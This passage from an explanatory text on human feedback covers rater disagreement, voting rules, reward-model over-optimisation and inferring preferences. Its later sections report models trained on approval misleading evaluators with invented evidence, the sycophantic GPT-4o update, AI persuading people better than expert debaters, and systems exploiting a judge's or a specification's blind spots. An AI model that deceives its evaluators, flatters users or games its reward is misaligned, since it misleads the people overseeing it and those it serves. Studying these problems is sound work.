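In *The Empty Signifier Problem*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) distinguish two ways of collecting human feedback. In the prescriptive approach, researchers give raters detailed guidelines and treat departures from them as noise. In the descriptive approach, researchers let raters interpret words such as "helpful" for themselves and treat their differences as something to study. People who collect feedback often blur the two approaches. Kirk and colleagues quote an early OpenAI paper that, on a single page, calls the evaluation of summaries subjective and discusses averaging away the "noise".

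### Where people ought to agree

The clearest evidence of error comes from jobs in which professionals apply a shared standard. *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, describes noise audits, in which several professionals at an organisation independently judge the same cases. At one insurance company, underwriters' prices for the same risks differed by several times as much as executives had expected. Different values can hardly justify this variation, since a customer's premium shouldn't depend on which underwriter was free that day.

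*The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad and colleagues, 2018) found disagreement that is closer to a difference of values. It collected tens of millions of answers from around the world to dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare when it can't save everyone. People generally preferred to save more lives, and to save humans over animals. They also tended to favour the young over the old, but this preference was much weaker in some countries than in others. Random carelessness would largely cancel out across so many answers, so it can't explain the gap between countries.

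### How often people agree about AI outputs

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, mentioned earlier, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants talked to 21 language models about subjects of their choice, many of them controversial, and rated the answers. In the US sample, the most popular model had a 45% chance of being someone's favourite when it appeared with three others picked at random. This is well above the 25% expected by chance, but people still preferred one of the other models more than half the time.

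Some of this disagreement is noise within individuals, and some comes from people asking about different things. But Kirk and colleagues found that preferences still differed among people who had asked essentially the same question, such as whether God exists. In a survey before the conversations, participants largely agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness matter, with average importance scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. They were much more divided about whether value alignment matters, with an average of 54 and a standard deviation of 26.

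Recent agreement rates vary widely with the task:

- People judging which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed 56.0% of the time in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026). Random answers would agree 50% of the time.
- Three raters made 400 comparisons of dementia-care dialogue for *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026). Their kappa, the measure of agreement used earlier, was 0.52.
- Three people following a detailed protocol gave identical labels to 70 of 100 comparisons in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), with a kappa of 0.71. The paper calls this task objectively decidable.

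Low agreement does not prove that people's values differ. The experts who checked formal mathematical statements in *Beyond Compilation* had a kappa of at most 0.27, even though whether a formula matches a theorem is not a matter of taste.

Agreement with a majority can also hide a lot of disagreement between individuals. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, the majority on each pair of arguments included 65% of people on average. If exactly 65% favoured one argument in every pair, two people picked at random would agree about 55% of the time (0.65² + 0.35²), and a model that always sided with the majority would still disagree with 35% of people on each pair. The model in the study matched the majority 72.0% of the time, which is higher than the 56.0% figure, but the two measure different things.

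For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI had about 1,000 people living in 19 countries rank four possible answers to each of up to 20 prompts, then compared their rankings with how GPT-5 Thinking applied its Model Spec. The two matched about 80% of the time, but this figure does not measure how often people agreed with each other. The mismatches clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI left disagreement among the participants for future research.

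In *CoVal*, a follow-up from January 2026, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues released the criteria that the same participants had written or rated for judging answers. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion with a positive rating was to avoid moral or religious commentary unless the user wanted it, and another was to include relevant Islamic context, so an answer can hardly satisfy both. In a test with 982 people, scores built from the criteria predicted an individual's choice between two answers a little over 60% of the time and matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75% of pairs.

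Neither PRISM nor OpenAI's survey gave people more information and asked them again, so these figures don't show how much of the disagreement was due to error. Whether people's views would converge after long reflection is a separate question, and it matters most for coherent extrapolated volition.

### Three residents and a circle

A robot that serves a whole household has to act on some combination of its members' views, and a majority vote on each pair of options seems the obvious way to combine them. Suppose three residents rank the places for the toys like this:

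- Maya: cupboard, shelf, basket
- Tom: shelf, basket, cupboard
- Lena: basket, cupboard, shelf

Two of the three people prefer the cupboard to the shelf, two prefer the shelf to the basket, and two prefer the basket to the cupboard. The majority verdicts therefore form a circle, as with the resident whose ranking changed from day to day, but here each person's ranking is steady and nobody has made a mistake.

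The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble goes beyond majority voting. With three or more options, no rule for turning individual rankings into a group ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- It works whatever rankings people hold.
- The group ranking covers every option and contains no circles.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's order of any two options depends only on how people rank those two against each other.
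- No single person's preferences always prevail.

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) write in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that the usual lesson is to relax the fourth condition, so that views about other options can affect how the group ranks a pair. Many rules are then possible, and they can produce different results. In one of their examples, 23 people rank three options, and each option comes first under one of three well-known voting rules. The winner therefore depends on the choice of rule, which the votes alone can't settle.

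### What a reward model does with five rankings

Suppose instead that five residents are choosing between a locked cupboard (A), a shelf by the window (B) and a shelf by the door (C). Three rank them A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A.

The cupboard beats each shelf by three votes to two, so it wins under majority rule. The Borda count, a voting method named after the 18th-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda, gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place:

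- A: 3 × 2 = 6
- B: (3 × 1) + (2 × 2) = 7
- C: 2 × 1 = 2

The window shelf wins, even though most residents would rather use the cupboard.

Reward models tend to follow the second method. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that a model fitted to pooled comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula ranks options by their Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and a model that can give each option any score. At the best fit, an option's average predicted chance of winning equals the average share of votes it won. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so the scores put the options in the same order as their vote shares, which are the Borda count on a different scale.

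For the five residents, the fitted scores are about 0.31 for the window shelf, 0 for the cupboard and −1.24 for the door shelf.

| Comparison | Residents who agree | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The model predicts each option's average share of the vote correctly. The window shelf, for example, wins 40% of votes against the cupboard and 100% against the other shelf, an average of 70%. The model predicts 58% and 82%, which also average 70%. But it wrongly ranks the window shelf above the cupboard, because three scores can't reproduce all three percentages.

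The window shelf might still be the better choice, because everyone ranks it first or second, while two residents rank the cupboard last. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) say in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable options over those with narrower but stronger support, and that critics think this rewards blandness. A household could reasonably vote to use the Borda count, but developers who adopt the Bradley–Terry formula to deal with noisy answers can end up with it without choosing it.

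A routine step in preparing the data can change which option wins. Many developers reduce several people's verdicts on a pair of options to the majority verdict before they train the reward model. Halpern and colleagues point out that this produces the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. The cupboard wins two contests, the window shelf one and the door shelf none, so the same five residents now get the cupboard.

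Without the door shelf, the cupboard wins by three votes to two under either method. Every resident ranks the door shelf directly below the window shelf, as they might a slightly worse copy, yet adding it makes the window shelf the Borda winner. This could easily happen with chatbots, which produce many paraphrases of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and colleagues that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others, but developers then have to decide which answers count as similar.

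Actual reward models differ from the theorem because they use one set of parameters to score every answer, so raising one score can change others. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that, when the score is a simple weighted sum of an answer's features, the best fit can rank an answer below one that everybody likes less. The proof does not show how common such cases are.

### Strong feelings and tactical answers

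All these rules leave out how much people care. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company asks students whether its college-admissions chatbot should mention the Pell Grant, US government aid for students from low-income families. Most of its customers are well off and would rather read about something else, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less.

Suppose a paragraph about the grant is irrelevant to 80% of students, who each lose one unit of benefit by reading it, while the other 20% each gain 20 units. Including it brings an average gain of 3.2 units (0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1), but 80% of students comparing the two answers would prefer the one without it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences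 could be dangerous.

Developers could ask for ratings instead, but people can exaggerate them. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of a rater who thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6. Her honest rating would make the average 5, but a rating of 0 would lower it to 4, which is closer to what she wants. The median is 6 either way, so using it removes her reason to lie, but it also ignores how strongly she objects. The Borda count can reward tactical answers too. If the three residents who want the cupboard pretended to like the window shelf least, the window shelf would fall to four points and the cupboard would win with the six it already had.

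### Choosing the rule in the open

Conitzer and colleagues accept that somebody has to choose a rule for combining people's judgements, and they want developers to choose it openly. In one version of their proposal, a jury ranks several answers to each prompt, and a published voting rule combines the rankings before the developer trains a reward model. In another, a model learns to predict how people with different characteristics would rate an answer. Developers then use it to simulate the ratings of a representative sample and combine them by a stated rule.

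The openness is a gain because people can object to a rule they can see. In the January 2026 follow-up to OpenAI's survey, for example, Hitzig and colleagues explain that they combined people's rankings by averaging positions, which amounts to a Borda count. They released both the full set of conflicting criteria and a shorter version that keeps up to four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt. They acknowledge that the shorter version often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives among participants. Anyone who dislikes their choices can use the full set to make different ones.

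Another response is to keep the spread of views instead of reducing it to a single score, as in the variance-aware reward models described earlier. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this distributional preference learning. They tested it on data in which some raters had picked the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one, with no label showing which criterion each rater had used. They then tried jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

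An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1% of these prompts. One of the distributional models did so for 32.1% when it ranked answers by their average scores, but for only 13.4% when it ranked them by the bottom 1% of their score distributions. With the second rule, its accuracy in judging helpfulness was only two points below the ordinary model's. So the improvement came from a cautious rule for using the distribution. That rule isn't neutral, because the harshest 1% of verdicts decide the ranking. This seems sensible when the objection is that an answer is dangerous, but much less so when one person in 100 just dislikes the topic.

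A system can also give different answers at different times. For Maya, Tom and Lena, a rule called a maximal lottery would pick each place for the toys a third of the time. Varying the answer may suit a chatbot that answers contested questions, but a household might prefer almost any fixed place for its toys so that people can find them.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to combining preferences at all. They argue that a pooled preference may not reflect what is good for people or what they could accept, and that the usual methods confuse judgements about a particular norm with overall preferences. A husband who would leave a toy box on the stairs, for example, may still agree that a household robot shouldn't create trip hazards. They propose negotiated standards under which many AI systems would follow different rules, instead of one system serving the preferences of all humanity.

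Negotiation could settle disputes that no vote can, because people can give reasons and trade concessions. Someone must still decide who takes part and what happens if the talks fail. Using separate systems for people who disagree works better in some settings than others. Two families can set up their robots differently, but Conitzer and colleagues note that a national government may need one system for everyone, and that systems with different goals may come into conflict.

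### Whose views a specification contains

A formal specification doesn't avoid these disagreements. If it assigns a utility of 0.4 to tripping on the stairs, somebody has decided how to weigh the husband's wish for tidy children against his father-in-law's safety. Dalrymple's 2022 plan would put proposed policies to something like a weighted majority vote of stakeholders, so somebody would also have to choose the stakeholders and the weights.

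The order of votes can also change the result. If Maya, Tom and Lena first vote between the shelf and the basket, then between the winner and the cupboard, the cupboard wins. If they start with the cupboard and the shelf, the basket wins. The option that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the specification.

Kirk and colleagues simulated what happens when a small group chooses for everyone. They repeatedly drew 100 people from their US sample, picked the language model those people rated highest on average, and measured how well it suited everybody else. All-male groups tended to choose models that suited the whole sample less well than representative groups did. All-white groups appeared to do slightly better than representative groups for the sample as a whole but worse for people who were not white, a difference that the overall average would not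 show.

Some people affected can't give a verdict. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that small children may need representatives. In the household, the toddler is among the most likely to fall over the toy box, and a specification will protect her only if whoever writes it or votes on it acts in her interest.

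## What happens when a system optimises for a flawed judge

Whether the judge is a resident, a household vote or a reward model, some of its verdicts will be wrong. In daily life these errors mostly do little harm, because the proposals people hear are largely unrelated to the weaknesses in their judgement. A neighbour who suggests keeping the toys in the cupboard hasn't searched through thousands of suggestions for the one the resident would most like to hear. A robot that searches for the highest-rated plan does something close to that, so it can exploit her mistakes even if nobody meant it to.

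### One bad plan in a thousand

Suppose the resident judges plans well, except that one plan in every 1,000 contains something that makes her wrongly rate it above any sound plan. If the robot generates n plans independently and picks the one she would rate highest, the chance that it picks a misjudged plan is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Plans the robot considers | Chance that it picks a misjudged one |
|---|---|
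| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

The resident judges 99.9% of plans correctly in every row. Carey's objection to approval-directed agents uses the same arithmetic. Framing effects make the problem worse, because a robot that also chooses how to describe its plans has more combinations of plan and description to search.

The example depends on the errors being large. Everyday noise is less dangerous, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show with a simple case. Suppose a plan's score is its true value plus a random error that averages zero, and both follow a bell curve. Then

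expected true value = average + (score − average) × V / (V + E),

where V is the variance of the true values and E the variance of the errors. If the two are equal, a plan that scores four points above average is really only two points above average. The search delivers half of what it seems to, but a higher score still means a better plan on average. So ordinary wavering, of the kind people showed over the kidney patients, wouldn't by itself make a harder search harmful. The damage comes from rare, large errors, or from errors that grow as plans become less like anything the judge has seen.

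### When the score rises and the results get worse

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming at it. A learned score is over-optimised when a system raises it so far that results get worse by the standard the score is meant to measure.

In 2022, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured what happens when a system optimises for a flawed judge. Collecting enough human verdicts would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They called its scores the gold standard and trained smaller reward models to imitate them, using about 90,000 comparisons in the main experiments. They then optimised a language model against a smaller reward model and tracked both scores. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

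One of their methods, best-of-n, resembles the robot's search. The language model writes n answers, and the system keeps the one with the highest learned score. The gold score then follows

R(d) = d(α − βd).

Here d measures how far the system's outputs have moved from where they started. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The constant α sets how fast the gold score improves at first, and β sets how fast over-optimisation reduces that gain. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance.

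With made-up constants of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the formula gives:

| Answers to choose from | Distance d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Gao and colleagues chose the formula from results with up to 1,000 answers, then tested it successfully with up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, where training changes the language model itself, the formula was d(α − β log d), which also rises to a peak and then falls.

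They attribute most of the fall to answers that differ from those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the reward model may learn to reward length and keep doing so after extra length stops helping. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance.

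The experiment measures the gap between a learned score and the judge it imitates. Gao and colleagues say that their set-up leaves out a second gap, between the judge's verdicts and what people want.

Some newer methods train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods also over-optimise, and that the reinforcement-learning formula fits them well. The study used GPT-4 as the judge, so it doesn't cover the second gap either.

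Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the amount of feedback. In their model, the gain is at most about

σ √(2 × min(K, log(pM))),

where σ is the spread in the true quality of answers, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds log(pM), further optimisation can't raise this ceiling and may do harm. The logarithm makes extra feedback a slow remedy. If p is 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by only 41%.

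A law of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their experiments, which used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. It also held when they added noise to the verdicts. But the noise was independent across comparisons, so it couldn't produce the shared, one-sided errors that a search can exploit.

### Training on human approval

A human judge can have the same problem as a reward model. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), using two tasks with known right answers. In one task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

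The researchers trained the models on rewards that stood in for human approval. For the questions, they used one reward model trained on people's evaluations of similar answers and another trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests available, because they had found that people mostly relied on a few simple tests.

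People then judged 250 items from each task, before and after training. The 35 people who judged answers were experienced readers and had three minutes per question. The ten who judged programs were students with Python experience, who had ten minutes and could run the code. Wen and colleagues paid them more for correct verdicts.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong verdicts, before → after training | Wrong outputs that people approved, before → after |
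|---|---|---|
| Questions, people's evaluations of similar answers | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, but the models got hardly any more answers right. In the first row, the evaluators ended up less accurate than a coin toss. Evaluators spent at least as long on the later outputs, so they hadn't become lazy. Most individual evaluators became less accurate, including 90% of those who judged programs. The models now supported wrong answers with more coherent arguments and more convincing evidence, some of it invented, and their wrong programs were harder to read.

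Nobody had instructed the models to mislead people. When the researchers rewarded answers for being correct instead of for looking correct, the models got more answers right and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the flawed reward was the cause. A detection method that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write faulty code did little better than chance on the models trained with the flawed reward.

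The models had about 7 billion parameters and are now old. Both tasks also put evaluators under time pressure, and they might have done better with more time or better tools. But a resident who approves a robot's plans between other chores also has little time to check them.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Sycophancy is a tendency to flatter users or agree with them even when doing so is inaccurate or bad for them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

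The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company wrote that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and probably amplified the shift. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* summarises the company's first explanation, that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

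Before launch, the update generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users, which it later called "the wrong call". Its Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but the written rule didn't stop the release because no launch test tracked sycophancy.

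OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. It began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

This is a real case of a company optimising for approval and getting behaviour it didn't want. It is weaker evidence about the cause than Wen's experiment, because several things changed at once and OpenAI hasn't published a test that separates their effects.

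### How much sycophancy comes from approval

Two studies from 2026 suggest that training with human preferences is at most a partial cause of sycophancy, although many researchers have blamed it for sycophancy in general.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr et al., 2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The models learned first to predict text, then to imitate example answers, and were then trained on preferences. On three benchmarks, they showed at least 92% as much sycophancy after the second stage as after the third. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. However, the models learned from fixed preference datasets, so the results don't rule out OpenAI's explanation, which involved live ratings from users.

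In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined the preferences themselves, distinguishing cases where the facts or the situation justified agreement from cases where they didn't. In Chatbot Arena, the answer people preferred was more agreeable than its rival 28.4% of the time and less agreeable 19.8% of the time, a gap of 8.6 points. The gap was 10.6 points in a second dataset and only 1.5 in a third, and it was often largest where agreement was appropriate.

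The exceptions matter more when a system is being optimised. When Chatbot Arena users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the preference for agreeable answers was 23.4 points. The corresponding figure in the third dataset, Community Alignment, was −2.3, so people slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. Community Alignment was designed to study diverse values and used raters from five countries, so the choice of judges and instructions may determine whether a system is rewarded for flattery.

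Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that putting a matching profile of the user before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven points on average across 14 models. A household robot that remembers its residents' opinions could therefore become more sycophantic without further training.

Sycophancy is hard to measure where there is no right answer. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) separates it into facets and finds that people associate the excitement facet, but not the obsequiousness facet, with positive qualities. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of several generations of Google's Gemini models, reports low average sycophancy over 8,830 scored cases. It also finds that more sycophantic answers tended to be less truthful, but a single AI judge scored both qualities at once, so the link may partly reflect that judge.

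A sycophantic adviser doesn't necessarily lead people to worse decisions. In Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), 1,500 people said which way they were leaning on problems such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger. They then made a final choice, in some cases after talking to a chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning. Talking to it still brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82.3% had predicted that it would push their choices further apart.

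The likely reason is that the chatbot also gave people useful information. A version with instructions to be more sycophantic had a weaker moderating effect, and users enjoyed it less and found it less useful. Conlon and Schwardmann also compared 54 other models and found no clear trend towards more sycophancy over time. These results are reassuring about advice on a person's own decisions, but less informative about a judge who has to approve the system's work, because the chatbot had no plan of its own that needed approval.

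### A judge who hears the system's arguments

When a system explains its plan, the explanation can affect the verdict as much as the plan does. The system can also apply best-of-n to its arguments. *Artificial Influence* (2023) notes that an AI system can write many candidate messages and send the most persuasive one.

Current systems are already very persuasive in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a human or an AI system that tried to persuade them, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters (four of them world champions), who chose the topics, prepared for weeks and could win up to £1,000.

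The debaters moved people by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something else, and AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. After the debaters had practised against the AI and studied what it would have said, the AI still led by 4.1 points. In the fourth experiment, people decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence.

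The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers limited its messages to human length and speed. Its advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it could supply and had little to do with accuracy. People were hardly more likely to suspect a persuader of making things up when more of its claims were false.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on people's attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading helps little if the system acts on the judge's approval at once. If a resident agrees on Monday to let the robot throw out a box of letters, she can't get them back by changing her mind in the autumn.

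The researchers told these systems to persuade, and the participants were giving opinions on policy rather than auditing an AI system's work. The experiments therefore show that a system could persuade a judge, but not that systems trained for approval will do so. Wen's results suggest that a weaker form of this persuasion can appear without instructions.

### Weak search, fresh verdicts and second thoughts

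A robot that considers ten plans before tidying a room will rarely find one that fools its owner. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) accept that most known cases of systems exploiting their objectives have been benign. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system that pursues a fixed objective about outcomes will cause a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Under the same conditions, limiting the system's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results.

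It is hard to know how much to optimise. In Gao's experiments, the learned score kept rising after the gold score had peaked, so a developer who watched only the learned score would have thought the system was still improving. Someone has to check the results against a better standard, at least occasionally.

The word "fixed" in the theorem leaves room for a judge who keeps giving new verdicts. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement-learning formula to estimate how much this would help. If developers divide the optimisation into k equal rounds and train a new reward model on fresh feedback for each, the gold score becomes

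R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

If the formula held exactly, the peak would be k times as high and k times as far out. Gao and colleagues didn't test the formula, and they warn that it must fail beyond some number of rounds.

Fresh verdicts correct a reward model that has drifted away from the judge, because the judge sees the strange new answers and marks them down. But new verdicts can't correct a mistake that the judge repeats. If Wen's evaluators had supplied the feedback for another round, they would have approved many of the same wrong answers.

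Judges can also revise their verdicts when they see the results. OpenAI's users liked the updated GPT-4o in the trial, but within three days of the full release the company could see that something was wrong, and it could restore the old model. Revising a verdict afterwards, like waiting to see how a plan turns out, does not help with harm that nobody can undo.

### Formal standards under the same pressure

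Replacing the judge with a formula doesn't remove the problem. Marklund's theorem covers both hand-written objectives and those learned from human choices. Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar point in arguing for concern about advanced AI, saying that it is hard to write a specification without leaving a substantial gap between what it states and what its writers intended. A search will find that gap as readily as it finds a resident's blind spot. In a small example, the robot left its shelf empty to satisfy a rule about what belonged there.

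Wen's programming experiment is another case. Its reward was a formal standard that a machine could check exactly, but it failed because a program can pass two simple tests without being correct. The researchers defined correctness with a much fuller set of tests, which held up better when they trained a model on it. How closely a standard matches its purpose matters more here than whether it is written in code, although a specification with a capped score is also meant to remove the reason to keep searching for a higher one.

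A written standard is easier to test against a hard search than a human judge is, and the test can be done before anyone relies on the standard. Dalrymple's 2022 plan includes such a search, and engineers can also run one against a reward model. If the resident is the judge, they would have to ask her about every plan, or train a model to predict her answers and search against that model.

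## Correcting flawed judgements before acting on them

Developers who know that a judge makes mistakes can try to correct the verdicts before a system searches for plans that score well by them. The easiest way is to collect more verdicts and average them. A system could also try to infer a person's values despite their mistakes, and developers could help people judge better.

### What averaging removes

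Suppose several people guess the weight of the toy box. It weighs 10 kilograms but looks heavier, so the guesses average 12 kilograms, and they vary around that average with a standard deviation of 4. The guesses therefore have a bias of 2 and a variance of 16. If n people guess independently, the expected squared error of their average is

bias² + variance/n.

Each guess is the true weight, plus the 2 kilograms that people tend to add, plus the guesser's own error. Averaging the guesses partly cancels out the individual errors but doesn't remove the 2 kilograms.

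| People guessing | Bias² | Variance/n | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 16 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.016 | 4.016 |

With sixteen people, the typical error (the square root of the last column) falls from about 4.5 kilograms to 2.2. With a thousand, it falls only to 2.0, and adding more people can never bring the squared error below 4.

The formula also holds only if people's individual errors are uncorrelated. If people talk before judging, or have all read the same misleading label, averaging helps less. With a correlation of 0.25 between any two people's errors, the variance term becomes 16 × (0.25 + 0.75/n). This never falls below 4, so the total never falls below 8.

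Pooling yes-or-no verdicts can make them less accurate. If three independent judges are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 65% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time.

Judges who make different mistakes are more useful together than judges who make the same ones. For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 416 people to 3,957 questions of the kind that arise when people oversee AI, such as whether a model is being deceptive. The errors of human committees and an AI model had a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.60 for two AI models. People and models were about equally accurate, so a panel without people would have lost the benefit of their different mistakes.

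We can estimate the variance by collecting more guesses and seeing how much they differ, but finding the bias requires weighing the box. Suppose the residents instead rate, from 0 to 100, how bad it would be to leave the box on the stairs. The average of many ratings would be steady, but we would have no independent measurement to check it for bias.

Developers can reduce a known bias by varying whatever causes it. If half the residents hear how many of the robot arm's movements are safe, and half hear how many hit someone, the average judgement depends on the mix of wordings rather than on a single one. Someone still has to justify splitting the wordings evenly.

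### Mistakes that look like preferences

If somebody makes the same mistake every time, a system that averages her choices will treat the mistake as a preference. Suppose a resident leaves the toys on the floor on nine nights out of ten. Researchers who use inverse reinforcement learning to infer people's goals from their behaviour often assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that the probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its value. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula again, and nine nights in ten gives a score gap of ln 9 ≈ 2.20 in favour of the floor. But the resident may want a tidy room and be too tired to put the toys away on those nights.

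A model of her particular bias could correct for this. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes work by Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman that infers people's preferences and planning biases together. One such bias is hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give too much weight to whatever comes soonest.

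In one such model, the resident divides the value of anything in the future by 1 plus the number of days until it arrives. An evening on the sofa is worth 4 to her, and a tidy room the next morning is worth 6.

| When she decides | Evening on the sofa | Tidy room the next morning | What she prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A week before | 4/8 = 0.50 | 6/9 ≈ 0.67 | To tidy |
| That evening | 4/1 = 4 | 6/2 = 3 | To sit down |

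One set of values and one bias explain both her plan to tidy and her failure to do it. A robot using this model would tidy the room for her, whereas one that assumed noisy rationality might leave the toys where they were.

The correction depends on treating the effect of delay as an error. The resident's sister might say that the resident's evening choice shows what she really wants, and that a week earlier she was only imagining a more energetic version of herself. Everything the resident does is consistent with both accounts.

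### Why behaviour can't settle the matter

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this problem is general. They describe a person by a reward function R, which measures how good each action is in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, bias and confusion. The policy she follows is π = p(R). A system designed to serve her has to work out R from π alone.

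Suppose the resident always puts the toys in the cupboard and never leaves them on the stairs. Here are three explanations:

| Explanation | Reward for cupboard | Reward for stairs | How she chooses | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest reward | Cupboard |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest reward | Cupboard |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Follows a fixed routine, whatever the rewards | Cupboard |

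The anti-rational explanation works for any person, however complicated. The planner −p does with R what p would do with −R. Then −p applied to −R gives p(−(−R)), which is p(R). So a person who pursues R behaves the same in every situation as a person who wants the opposite but always acts against that desire.

Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the system knows the person's policy perfectly, so more observation doesn't help. Asking her doesn't help either if the system treats her answer as just another action. An anti-rational resident who wanted the toys on the stairs would say she wanted them in the cupboard.

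The explanations differ only in how the robot would act on them. It would put the toys away if it accepted the rational one, but put them on the stairs if it accepted the anti-rational one. It would do the latter efficiently because it doesn't share her supposed perversity.

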